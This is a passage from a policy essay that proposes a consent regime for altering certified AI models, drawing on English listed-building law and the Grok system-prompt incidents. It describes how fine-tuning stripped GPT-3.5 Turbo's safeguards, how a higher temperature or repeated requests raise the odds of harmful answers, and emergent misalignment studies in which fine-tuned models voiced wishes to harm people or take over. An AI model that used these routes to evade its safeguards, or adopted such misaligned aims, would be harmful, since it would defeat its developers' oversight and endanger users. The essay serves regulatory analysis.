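The rule also needs an enforcer with standing to sue. American drafters have to work with the majority's view, even though the dissent may well have been right about the precedents, as Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) argues. A campaign group alarmed by an altered version of Model A would probably do no better than the Trust. A person whom the model had injured could sue, but only after the injury. An American consent rule should therefore give a public body an express power to seek an order against unapproved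 changes. English courts require only a "sufficient interest", so outside groups would be more useful there.

### New York's landmarks law and Penn Central

The American rules that do bind private owners are mostly local. Under New York City's 1965 landmarks law, the owner of a landmark needs permission from the city's Landmarks Preservation Commission before altering or demolishing it. If the work would affect the building's protected features, the owner must apply for a certificate of appropriateness. The commission holds a public hearing, then grants or refuses the certificate based on whether the change suits the building. This is close to listed-building consent, except that the specialist body makes the decision itself.

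The most important test of the law concerned Grand Central Terminal, which the city had made a landmark in 1967. The owner, the Penn Central railway company, leased the space above the terminal to a developer who wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys. One design would have put the tower on top of the terminal, and another would also have removed part of the façade. The commission refused both after hearing more than eighty witnesses. Penn Central then argued that the city had in effect taken its property and owed it compensation under the Constitution.

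The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the city in 1978. It considered the law's economic effect on the owner, how far the law upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Penn Central could go on running the terminal as it always had and did not dispute that it could earn a reasonable return. It could also transfer its unused building rights to some nearby sites, and the commission had not ruled out a smaller tower. Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that New York had singled out about 400 buildings from more than a million and made their owners pay for a benefit to everybody.

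Under *Penn Central*, an American city can usually refuse an alteration without paying compensation. This matters because having to pay can severely weaken a system of control, as it did in England before 1968. An AI regulator could make a similar argument for refusing a change without compensation. If it refused the May version of Model A, the developer could still sell the January version, as it could when it got the certificate. The developer also chose to seek certification, though that argument is weaker if it cannot lawfully release a model without a certificate.

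The argument would be weaker if a refusal made the existing model worthless, for example by blocking the only repair for a serious security flaw, or if the regulator withdrew the original certificate. New York's law handles the comparable problem with a hardship procedure for owners who cannot earn a reasonable return, and an AI statute could include one. Rehnquist's complaint has less force against the AI rule, which burdens the people whose product creates the risk.

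### Churches that approve their own alterations

The 1990 Act lets religious denominations with satisfactory controls of their own alter or extend a place of worship without listed-building consent, if the building is in religious use both before and after the work. SPAB names seven such bodies, including the Anglican churches of England and Wales, the Roman Catholics, the Methodists and two Baptist unions. Changes to the outside will probably still need planning permission. The exemption covers many of England's most important listed buildings, because Church of England churches make up about 45% of all Grade I buildings.

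Even with the exemption, a parish that wants to replace its Victorian pews with chairs must apply for a "faculty", the church's own form of consent. A committee of people who know about church buildings advises on the proposal. The parish puts up a public notice and, for significant changes, consults bodies such as Historic England. The chancellor of the diocese, a judge in the church's courts, then decides, and there is a right of appeal.

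The government controls who may use the exemption, and in 1994 limited it to denominations whose procedures met a published code. Under the code, a body independent of the congregation that wants the work must make the decision. That body must have expert advice and consult outsiders, and the denomination must have a way to settle disputes and deal with breaches.

An AI regulator could likewise accredit developers to approve their own changes. Model A's developer would set up a review board that excluded the team requesting the change and included some members from outside the company. The board would notify the regulator of each application, hear objections and publish its reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The regulator could inspect the board's decisions and withdraw accreditation. Letting developers approve changes would save a lot of time, and their staff probably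 understand the model better than any official does.

A developer's own board would find it hard to be as independent as a diocesan chancellor. A diocese has hundreds of parishes, and its chancellor loses nothing by telling one of them to keep its pews. A frontier developer may depend on a single family of models for most of its income, and refusing a change could let a competitor get ahead. Board members who are employees or hold shares would feel pressure to approve changes, even if the board were formally separate from the rest of the company.

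The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let authorised Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, a modified version of an older airliner. During development, after an early safety assessment, Boeing gave one piece of software, MCAS, much more power to push the aircraft's nose down. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A consent rule is meant to cover changes like this one, made after a safety assessment.

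Self-approval therefore looks reasonable for changes whose risks the regulator already understands, such as routine fine-tuning with a good record. It looks much less reasonable for a new tool or a retrained model, where the developer has the most to gain from approval.

### Should small modifiers have to ask?

A duty on everyone would also apply to the software company that fine-tuned its own copy of Model A on legal documents. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines whether such companies should be regulated. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, either by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that extends what it can do. The definition excludes people who use the model without modifying it.

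The case for binding these people is that they can undo the original developer's safety work, either by making a model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues stress that they can do either without meaning to. In one experiment they cite, from a 2023 paper, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though by less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and developers have since improved their defences, but the result shows that a modifier's size or budget is a poor guide to the risk. The EU's one-third rule is based on the amount of computation, and a ten-example fine-tune would fall far below its threshold.

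The first objection to requiring consent for every fine-tune is the number of applications. If 20,000 business customers each fine-tuned Model A twice a year, they would submit 40,000 applications for that one model, more than one and a half times as many as all of England's councils decide for listed buildings in a year. Most of the changes would be harmless, and the paperwork and delay would hurt a small company more than a large one.

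Small modifiers may also be unable to answer the regulator's questions. The owner of a listed house can look at the staircase and hire an architect to describe it, but the software company has probably never seen the original training data or the full safety tests. It may therefore not know which safeguards could be weakened by training the model on its legal documents. Requiring such a company to prove that its version is still safe would often prevent it from making one.

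Williams and colleagues set out three policies. A government could regulate modifiers directly, preferably only those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. It could instead make the original developer control what modifiers do, for instance by restricting the changes its service allows. Or it could leave modifiers to voluntary guidance and the ordinary law of negligence. They recommend issuing guidance now and including some duties to control modifiers in any regulation of original developers. They would keep direct duties in reserve for modifiers who can still raise the risk too far.

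They prefer to start with the developer, which seems right for models whose weights are private. The developer runs the fine-tuning service, sees every job and has the tests. It could apply once for consent to offer the service, on condition that it screened customers' training data and retested each finished version. The software company would not need its own consent as long as it stayed within those terms. Similarly, under section 16 of the 1990 Act, listed-building consent normally benefits the building and everyone with an interest in it, so a new owner can rely on consent the previous owner obtained.

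The paper acknowledges that relying on the developer alone has drawbacks. The developer cannot foresee every modification. It may also ban useful ones to protect itself, and it would benefit from such a ban if the modifier were a competitor. If its controls fail, the regulator may have no power over the person who made the dangerous version. Voluntary guidance would help the software company, which wants to avoid trouble, but it would not stop a modifier who is trying to remove the model's refusals. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer check modifications at all.

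For those reasons, the better rule is probably that anyone who puts an altered version of Model A into use needs consent, but a customer who uses an approved service as intended already has it. A company that went outside the service's terms, or worked on its own copy of the weights, would have to apply for its own consent if its changes would affect the certified safety properties. The original developer would have to give it the information it needed to apply.

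The criminal offence should be narrower than the English one. It is fair to expect a homeowner to check whether a house is listed, because the list is public. But a small firm may be unable to discover that its fine-tune has weakened a safeguard, or that the service it used was in breach of its consent. The regulator should be able to order such a firm to stop using the altered version, but only a firm that knew of the problem, or ignored an obvious sign of it, should face prosecution.

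## What the certificate covers

A rule against deploying an altered version of Model A depends on what counts as Model A. If the certificate covers only the weights, the developer can rewrite the system prompt without seeking approval. If it covers everything the developer runs, replacing a broken server might count as an alteration. The same problem arises with listed houses in English law, which protects almost every part of them by default and lets officials make exceptions.

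### The house and its fixtures

Listing protects the whole building, inside and out. Under section 1(5) of the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990*, it also protects any object or structure fixed to the building, and some structures in the grounds, even if the list entry doesn't mention them. Many older entries are just a short description, and Historic England's *Listed Building Consent* (2021) warns that even a detailed modern entry is not a complete record of what matters. An owner therefore can't assume that a chimneypiece missing from the entry is unprotected.

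Staircases, wall panelling and fitted cupboards normally count as fixed, while pictures on hooks and ordinary tables and chairs do not. In harder cases, the courts ask how firmly the object is attached and what the attachment is for. This test comes from property law, which uses it to decide what a buyer gets with a house.

Lord Carnwath (2020), in *Dill v Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government*, reviewed the main cases. In one from 1966, Lord Justice Russell held that portrait panels, a large carving and a wooden St George on horseback were all part of a listed building because they were fixed there as part of a permanent architectural scheme. A 1977 dispute over the sale of a house concerned a half-ton statue of a Greek athlete on the west lawn. Most of the judges thought the plinth was part of the land but the statue was not, because the garden's design required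 something at that spot but the owner could choose what. The plinth had once held a sundial. An object that rests on its own weight can still be a fixture if it belongs to the overall design.

### Structures in the grounds

A free-standing structure is part of the listed building if it stands within the "curtilage", roughly the land around and associated with a building, and has formed part of that land since before 1 July 1948. Courts usually decide whether a structure is within the curtilage by looking at the physical layout, who has owned the structure and the building, and what they have been used for.

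Historic England's *Listed Buildings and Curtilage* (2018) uses invented examples to show what a listing covers. An eighteenth-century coach house stands 60 metres from a listed house, in the same garden and ownership, and the family uses it as a garage. The listing almost certainly covers it, but would not cover a garage built there in the 1960s. Whether listing covers a lodge two and a half miles from its country house is arguable. A working barn close to a listed farmhouse is probably outside the curtilage, because its use is agricultural and the farmhouse's is domestic.

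In another example, a gardener's cottage stands in the grounds of a house listed in 1986. The listing would not cover the cottage if the owner had sold it in the 1970s, but would still cover it if the owner sold it after 1986, because once the house is listed, only a change to the list can alter what is protected. An AI certificate needs the same rule. Otherwise Model A's developer could transfer a filter to a subsidiary and then argue that the filter was no longer part of the model.

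Copying the 1948 date would do harm, because a new free-standing building in a listed house's garden usually needs ordinary planning permission but not listed-building consent. By analogy, the code-running tool that Model A's developer added in May would be like a new shed, separate from the certified version and outside the rule. The certificate therefore has to define anything newly connected to the model as an alteration.

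Whether a change to something covered needs consent depends on the effect of the change. Historic England points out that an owner can even demolish a curtilage building without consent if it has no special interest of its own and adds none to the main building.

### Leaving parts out

Since 25 June 2013, section 1(5A) has allowed a list entry in England to exclude a fixed object or a curtilage structure from the listed building, or to state that some feature of the building has no special interest. Historic England's *Listing & the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act* gives the former BBC Television Centre in London as a suitable case, because it is a large complex built in several phases and only some of its interiors matter. Older entries do not get these exceptions automatically.

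Historic England expects to exclude interiors mainly in modern buildings, because it has to be certain that nothing of interest is hidden. It also won't judge what it has not seen, so an owner who wants exclusions has good reason to give it access to the whole building.

A workable default for an AI regulator is that the certified version includes everything in operation when the regulator tested Model A. The developer can ask for exclusions if it provides enough access to justify them. Billing software and the colours of the web page would be easy to exclude, but part of the weights would be hard to exclude because nobody can yet inspect a block of them in a frontier model and be sure that it has no bearing on safety.

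### The urns at Idlicote House

A broad default can go wrong. In 2009 Marcus Dill sold two early eighteenth-century lead urns, each on a limestone pedestal, for £55,000, not knowing that the government had listed both urns as buildings in 1986. His family had owned them for decades and had moved them from house to house, most recently in 1973 to Idlicote House in Warwickshire. Nothing fixed the urns to the pedestals or the pedestals to the ground. Dill had told English Heritage, then the national heritage body, about the sale, but it did not respond.

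The local council learned of the sale in 2014. It refused Dill retrospective consent and in 2016 ordered him to put the urns back, although they had left the country. He appealed, arguing that the urns were not buildings. A planning inspector ruled that being on the list made them buildings, and the High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed.

In May 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Carnwath held that a listed building has to be a building as well as being on the list, and that someone at risk of prosecution must be able to argue that it isn't one. For objects listed in their own right, the test is size, permanence and degree of physical attachment. An earlier court had used that test to hold that a 40-metre marquee, which a hotel put up for eight months of the year, was a building. The judges did not decide whether the urns were buildings. Moving them had taken a small crane,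 but they were not very large and came away easily. The council withdrew its order in June, as World Construction Network reported, so nobody ruled on the point.

Carnwath criticised a "disturbing lack of clarity" about how officials decided such cases. Eleven years after the sale, Dill still had no official explanation of why his urns counted as buildings, and nobody could find the original listing decision or its supporting papers. An AI regulator should publish its criteria for what belongs to a certified version and keep the test records with the certificate. A developer accused of an unapproved change should also be free to argue that what it changed was never part of that version.

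### Grok's system prompt

For AI, the most common dispute is likely to be about the software around the weights. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even in unrelated conversations. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt early that day. By xAI's account, the weights were not changed. The new text directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company statement quoted by IT-Online.

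Whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February.

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The explanation reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* is that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI again said the underlying model was not at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the problem to an update,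 late on 7 July, of what it called an "upstream code path", presumably code that runs before a message reaches the model.

Outsiders could not verify much of this. xAI had also released an updated Grok on 4 July, so more than one thing had changed that week. The US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which of the checks promised in May it had introduced.

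A certificate limited to the weights would not have covered the May edit. If the certificate had also recorded the text of the prompt, the edit would have been an obvious alteration, though the record would not have stopped the person who made it. The July fault is harder to detect because, if code added the instruction while Grok was running, the prompt on file could have matched the certificate exactly. The certificate therefore also has to cover the code that assembles the prompt.

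### Where the model ends

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed boundary between models and systems in 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, which is how those parameters are arranged. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By these definitions, both Grok incidents, as xAI described them, involved changes to a system.

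The boundary matters because companies and courts use it to assign blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chatbot application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of their system had drawn out the behaviour. The facial-recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. A developer could similarly defend a change to Model A by saying that it altered only a separate component and not the certified model.

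The two questions about fixtures help here, but they have different answers for a system prompt. It is attached as loosely as Dill's urns, since an employee can replace it in seconds. But its purpose is to shape every response, and the regulator tested the responses with it in place. Purpose is the better guide for software. In practice, a component belongs to the certified version if the January test results could have been different without it.

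By that test the sampling settings belong too. A model gives each possible next word a score, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word at random. If word *i* has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that a harmful request leaves two realistic first words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and that the refusal scores 4 points higher. At T = 1 the helpful answer begins 1.8% of the time. At T = 2 it begins 11.9% of the time, with exactly the same weights. Real answers involve many such choices, so the effect on a whole answer could be larger or smaller.

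Covering tools extends the certificate further beyond the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions using other software. It classifies an agent as a system, and points out that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, often with different companies responsible. In the paper's view, the most important factors for regulation are the field the agent works in, what it can do to the outside world and whose rights are affected. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and a certificate could use the same inventory. "Code tool" would be too vague an entry, because a tool that runs code in a sealed test environment is very different from one that can change a company's live database.

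Some agents also change without any update, by storing memories of earlier work and adjusting to feedback. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. The certificate should at least record whether the model keeps any information from one conversation to the next.

### When two versions are the same

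Even if the certificate lists all of these components, it must also provide a way to tell whether the June version is the same model as the January version. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, distinguishes whether a system remains the same over time from whether copies that exist at the same time are the same system, and argues that the AI Act has a mechanism for the first question but no test of its own for the second.

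Ferrario proposes defining an AI system by its intended function, the requirements it must meet to function properly, such as accuracy and fairness, and how well it meets them. A system stays the same while all three stay the same, and two copies are the same system if they match on all three. In one example, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it nightly for a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy holds steady, but the explanations become useless, and many doctors no longer think it is the system they were given. By Ferrario's test they are right, unless the provider had specified the changes in advance and the overall measure of performance could accommodate them.

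This test captures the behaviour people care about, but it is less useful for a certificate. Model A's intended function is almost anything, so the first part of the test is of little use. An overall measure can also stay level while accuracy improves and refusals get worse. The main problem is that under a consent rule the developer has to know beforehand whether it is making an alteration, but somebody would have to test the June version thoroughly to learn whether it was the same.

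The European Commission's approach to a developer's own changes has the opposite problem, because it would let the January certificate cover the June version. A certificate should instead identify Model A by its exact files and settings. Whether an altered version behaves well enough is then decided through the application.

Under this approach, identical files and settings in ten data centres count as one certified version, while a copy with the same weights but no filters counts as an altered one. English law is similarly strict about parts. Carnwath cites a ruling that dismantling a listed building does not remove protection from its pieces.

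### A certificate for Model A

The certificate could open with this clause: "Except for the listed exclusions, the certified version is everything that affected Model A's answers or actions during the January tests, whether or not it appears in an entry below. Anything added later is an alteration."

| Entry | What the certificate records | What it would catch | What it would not catch |
|---|---|---|---|
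| Weights | A digital fingerprint of the weights and any add-on grids | The February fine-tune, and the software company's legal version | A new model trained to imitate Model A, which would need its own certificate |
| System prompt | The developer's full text, and limits on what customers may add | The April rewrite, or an edit like Grok's in May 2025 | A user who types similar instructions into the conversation |
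| Filters | A fingerprint of each filter, and its threshold | A loosened threshold or a filter switched off | A new trick that gets past an unchanged filter |
| Tools | "None" | The code-running tool added in May | A user who copies out the model's code and runs it |
| Settings | The highest permitted temperature, and a cap on computation per answer | A higher temperature, or more time to reason about each request | A user who keeps asking until the model complies |
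| Memory | "Nothing kept between conversations" | A new feature that remembers users | Gradual persuasion within one long conversation |
| Connecting code | The version that assembles prompts and passes messages | A fault introduced by an update, like Grok's in July 2025 | A fault already present in January that the tests missed |
| Exclusions | Billing, page design and replacement of like-for-like servers | Nothing, by design | A page redesign that hides a safety warning |

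A fingerprint here is a short code that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes even one weight, the code will almost certainly change. This is far more exact than a list entry that says "Limestone and lead", and an inspector can compare it with the version in use. But it is also oversensitive, because developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and that would change the fingerprint even if the answers hardly changed. The certificate could list several stored forms, provided the regulator had tested each one.

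The settings entry has an obvious gap. In the example above, a user who makes the same harmful request ten times at T = 1 has about a 17% chance of getting at least one answer that starts helpfully, even though nothing has been altered. A limit on repeated requests would reduce that chance. If the developer had such a limit in January, the opening clause already makes it part of the certified version.

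The certificate's entry on prompts follows the judges who treated a statue separately from its plinth. The developer's safety instructions correspond to the plinth and must stay as they were when the model was certified. The text that business customers add, for a travel agency or a law firm for example, corresponds to the statue, and they can change it within the limits the regulator tested. Without this distinction, a customer would be altering a certified model just by writing a new greeting.

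Some of these entries can't be public, because an attacker who knew the filters' thresholds could aim just below them. The regulator could publish the prompt, tools, memory and exclusions and keep the thresholds in a confidential annex. A company that builds on Model A would need to see the parts of the annex relevant to its own changes. Otherwise, like Dill, it could breach an entry it had never seen.

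## Which changes need consent

If the certificate records everything that affected Model A's answers in January, almost any later change counts as an alteration, even a corrected spelling in the system prompt. The developer should not have to seek consent for every alteration, so the rule needs a test for which ones matter enough to require it. English law bases its test on whether the work affects what makes the building special. The European Commission has preferred a test based on the amount of computation used to make the change, which is much easier to measure but a poor guide to the change's effect.

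### The effect on special interest

Under section 7 of the 1990 Act, an alteration needs consent if it would affect the building's character, however small or cheap the work is. Historic England helps owners apply this test by sorting works into three groups. Some plainly have no effect, such as clearing leaves out of gutters, and never need consent. Others plainly affect character, such as changing a nineteenth-century roof structure, and always need it. Whether works in the third group need consent depends on how the builder does the work and how much of it there is.

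Rewiring belongs to the third group. New cables that follow the old routes probably need no consent, but cutting a channel through historic plaster normally does. Insulating between the joists of a loft floor needs no consent, but insulating at rafter level does. An owner can usually fit a second layer of glazing inside a window without consent if it leaves only a few screw holes, but not if the fitter has to cut into the shutters. In each pair, the owner has the same purpose and may well spend about the same amount.

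The owner also has to know whether the part being changed has special interest. Replacing a modern kitchen is usually harmless, but in a listed post-war house the original kitchen may be part of the reason for listing.

### Like for like

Many repairs do not need consent because they are like for like, which Historic England defines as compatible both physically and visually. Repainting a house from magnolia to pale cream is unlikely to need consent. Repainting it the same colour does need consent if the new paint does not let water through, because moisture trapped in the wall can damage it.

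It can be hard to establish that a repair is like for like. Matthew Williams, a surveyor writing in the *Built Environment Journal* (2026), gives the example of mortar, where the new mix may not exactly match the old one, and advises getting the council's agreement in writing before starting. Cheltenham Borough Council's *Do I need listed building consent?* requires consent for a replacement window even if the design, material and finish are identical, presumably because the old window is itself part of what the listing protects. Scheduled monuments, which are mostly archaeological sites and ruins, come under a separate law, and Historic England's *Making Changes to Heritage Assets* says that even repairs to them almost always need consent. That rule avoids arguments about what matches but leads to many more applications.

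Moving Model A's files unchanged to a new server of the same kind is like for like, but retraining a lost version from the same data is not. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) ran each of 36 fine-tuning set-ups 59 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines such things as the order of the examples. In one set-up, meant to produce a detector of false answers, most runs scored about 0.97 for accuracy, but roughly one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than guessing. These were mostly small models doing a narrow job, and a frontier model may vary less between runs. Even so, repeating a fine-tune produces a new version, which the January tests did not cover.

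### Improvements need consent too

In England, works to a listed building can need consent whether their effect is good or bad. An owner who wants to rebuild a missing wing has to apply, even though the work might make the house more faithful to its original design. The authority can then agree that the work is an improvement.

In the AI version, a developer that wanted to fine-tune Model A to refuse more harmful requests would have to apply for consent, since refusals are among the properties the regulator certified. This would delay a change that might make people safer, but an exemption for improvements would let the developer decide what counts as one. The developer considered the February fine-tune an improvement, because it was meant to stop Model A refusing harmless requests. Corrective training can also fail in ways that ordinary tests miss, as an experiment described below found.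 The rule needs a separate provision for urgent repairs.

### Certificates for owners in doubt

An owner who is unsure whether the trigger applies can ask an architect, who can advise but can't give certainty. The council may write a letter of comfort, which does not bind it, or discuss the scheme before an application, often for a fee. For certainty, the owner can apply for a Certificate of Lawfulness of Proposed Works. The council must issue the certificate if it is satisfied that the works described would not affect the building's character, and must refuse it otherwise. The application is free and the certificate lasts ten years, whereas a consent usually gives the owner three years for the works. Nobody can get a certificate for works already carried out.

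An AI regulator could offer a similar certificate. The developer would submit the altered version with its test results, and the regulator would confirm in writing that no certified safety property had changed. This is a narrower decision than whether to grant consent, because the regulator need only decide whether the change has an effect, not whether the effect is acceptable. Certificates would be most useful to small businesses like the software company with the legal version.

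The certificate's ten-year life would not suit a model. Laying cable along an old route affects a wall in much the same way in the ninth year as in the first, but a new system prompt that is harmless with this year's filters may not be harmless with next year's. A certificate for Model A should name the exact files and lapse when anything else in the certified version changes. The ban on retrospective certificates should stay, because without it developers would release changes first and apply for certificates afterwards.

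### Computation and cost

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, the threshold for Model A is 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the software company's legal fine-tune uses 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of that threshold. The company could carry out 9,999 such fine-tunes, each on top of the last, and the total would still be under the threshold.

Computation has advantages as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and it leaves little to dispute afterwards. Williams and colleagues compare possible triggers for regulating downstream modifiers and class computation as relatively easy to measure, but they point out that a modifier can stop just below a threshold. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by people who work in compliance, adds that modifiers may struggle to estimate the figure without information from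 the original developer.

A computation threshold can miss large gains in ability too. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Tom Davidson and others studied techniques applied after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools. Most of them improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If that held for Model A, a change well below the threshold could improve the model as much as training it with 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations would.

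A trigger based on spending has the same gap. No workable threshold would catch the ten-example fine-tune of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and loosening a filter or rewriting a prompt costs almost nothing beyond the time of the person doing it.

### Emergent misalignment

A fine-tune can also change a model in areas unrelated to the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues found this by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended.

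*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or in those fine-tuned on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered.

The researchers had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes most gibberish. The commonly quoted rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4o, 20%, comes from eight questions the researchers picked because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide, and it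 is still far too high for a public product.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve models with public weights. They trained two copies of each model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared how the copies completed 240 neutral sentences. In one sentence, someone the speaker trusted had betrayed them. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, completed it by having the speaker end the friendship, while the insecure copy had the speaker "track them down and confront them with a gun".

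GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the twelve public models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Across all thirteen models, the effect tended to grow with size (correlation 0.67). This is a problem for a rule about frontier models, which are probably at the larger end, though thirteen models is a small sample.

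Emergent misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one 40-step run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8, with no significant misalignment. Stopping early avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. That may be too optimistic in general, because all twelve models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early never solved the problem while keeping a comparable share of what the model had learned.

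Their result also shows how little a computation threshold could help. The acceptable and unacceptable versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 came from the same run, 32 steps apart. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or word-piece, of text. If the 5,400 training examples averaged 500 tokens each, which is a guess, the whole fine-tune took at most

6 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × (5,400 × 500) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

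That is roughly ten million times below Model A's threshold.

Some later studies make the effect look less robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately after training on a few good examples, largely because of the lengths of the responses. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. However, *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after training on harmless material. A model trained on a set of aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%).

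So whether fine-tuning data is harmful does not reliably show whether it will affect a model's behaviour. Researchers may get better at predicting these effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that distance from the training data, measured in the original model's internal representations before fine-tuning, predicts harmful responses afterwards. For now, a regulator could not rely on a description of the fine-tune to decide whether it needs consent.

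### Lists of changes

A rule could instead list the kinds of change that need consent, as other industries do with some success. In the EU and UK, a drug company can make a minor change to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for one that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Aviation regulators treat a modification as minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as an aircraft's weight, balance, strength and reliability. A very extensive modification may need a new certificate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar tiered approach for AI.

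These lists work because engineers know fairly well which properties a part can affect. The categories for AI models are cruder. Endal and colleagues describe a scheme by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg that treats a change as substantial if it involves fine-tuning, a new architecture or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). Changing prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents is usually insubstantial. The scheme gives useful certainty to a firm that sells chatbots built on somebody else's model, but it would class the May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt as insubstantial and every routine fine-tune as substantial.

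The list of changes that need consent could refer to the training data, for example by including any fine-tune on material about biological weapons. Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between such material and ordinary biology. Inspecting the data also may not reveal the danger. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model. In the paper's own experiments, misalignment spread even though the model being trained wrote all the text itself and the misaligned model only supplied the probability that it would have written each word.

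### Measuring the altered model

The remaining option is to test the altered model and compare it with the original. The fullest proposal for this is in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study was meant to help decide when a modified model counts as new, but its measures could also determine which changes need consent.

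Their preferred method is to test each version on a wide range of tasks and reduce the results to a capability profile, a short list of scores for broad mental abilities. If the certified version has scores C₁ to Cₙ and the altered version has scores C′₁ to C′ₙ, there are two simple ways to express the distance between them:

L1 = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + … + |Cₙ − C′ₙ|

L∞ = the largest of these differences.

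Suppose Model A scored 3.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.0 in January, and an altered version scores 3.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 2.1. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, so L1 (their sum) is 0.7 and L∞ (the largest) is 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, the developer would need consent under L1 but not under L∞. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it counts every change. They set no limit and regard the choice of limit as a policy decision.

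Two versions can have the same profile and still answer individual questions differently. To detect this, the study suggests CAPA, or chance-adjusted probability agreement, a measure that Shashwat Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses multiple-choice questions and the probability that each version gives to each option:

CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the two versions' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and then average over all the questions. E is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If the versions give the right answer average probabilities of p and q, and every question has n options, then

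E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (n − 1).

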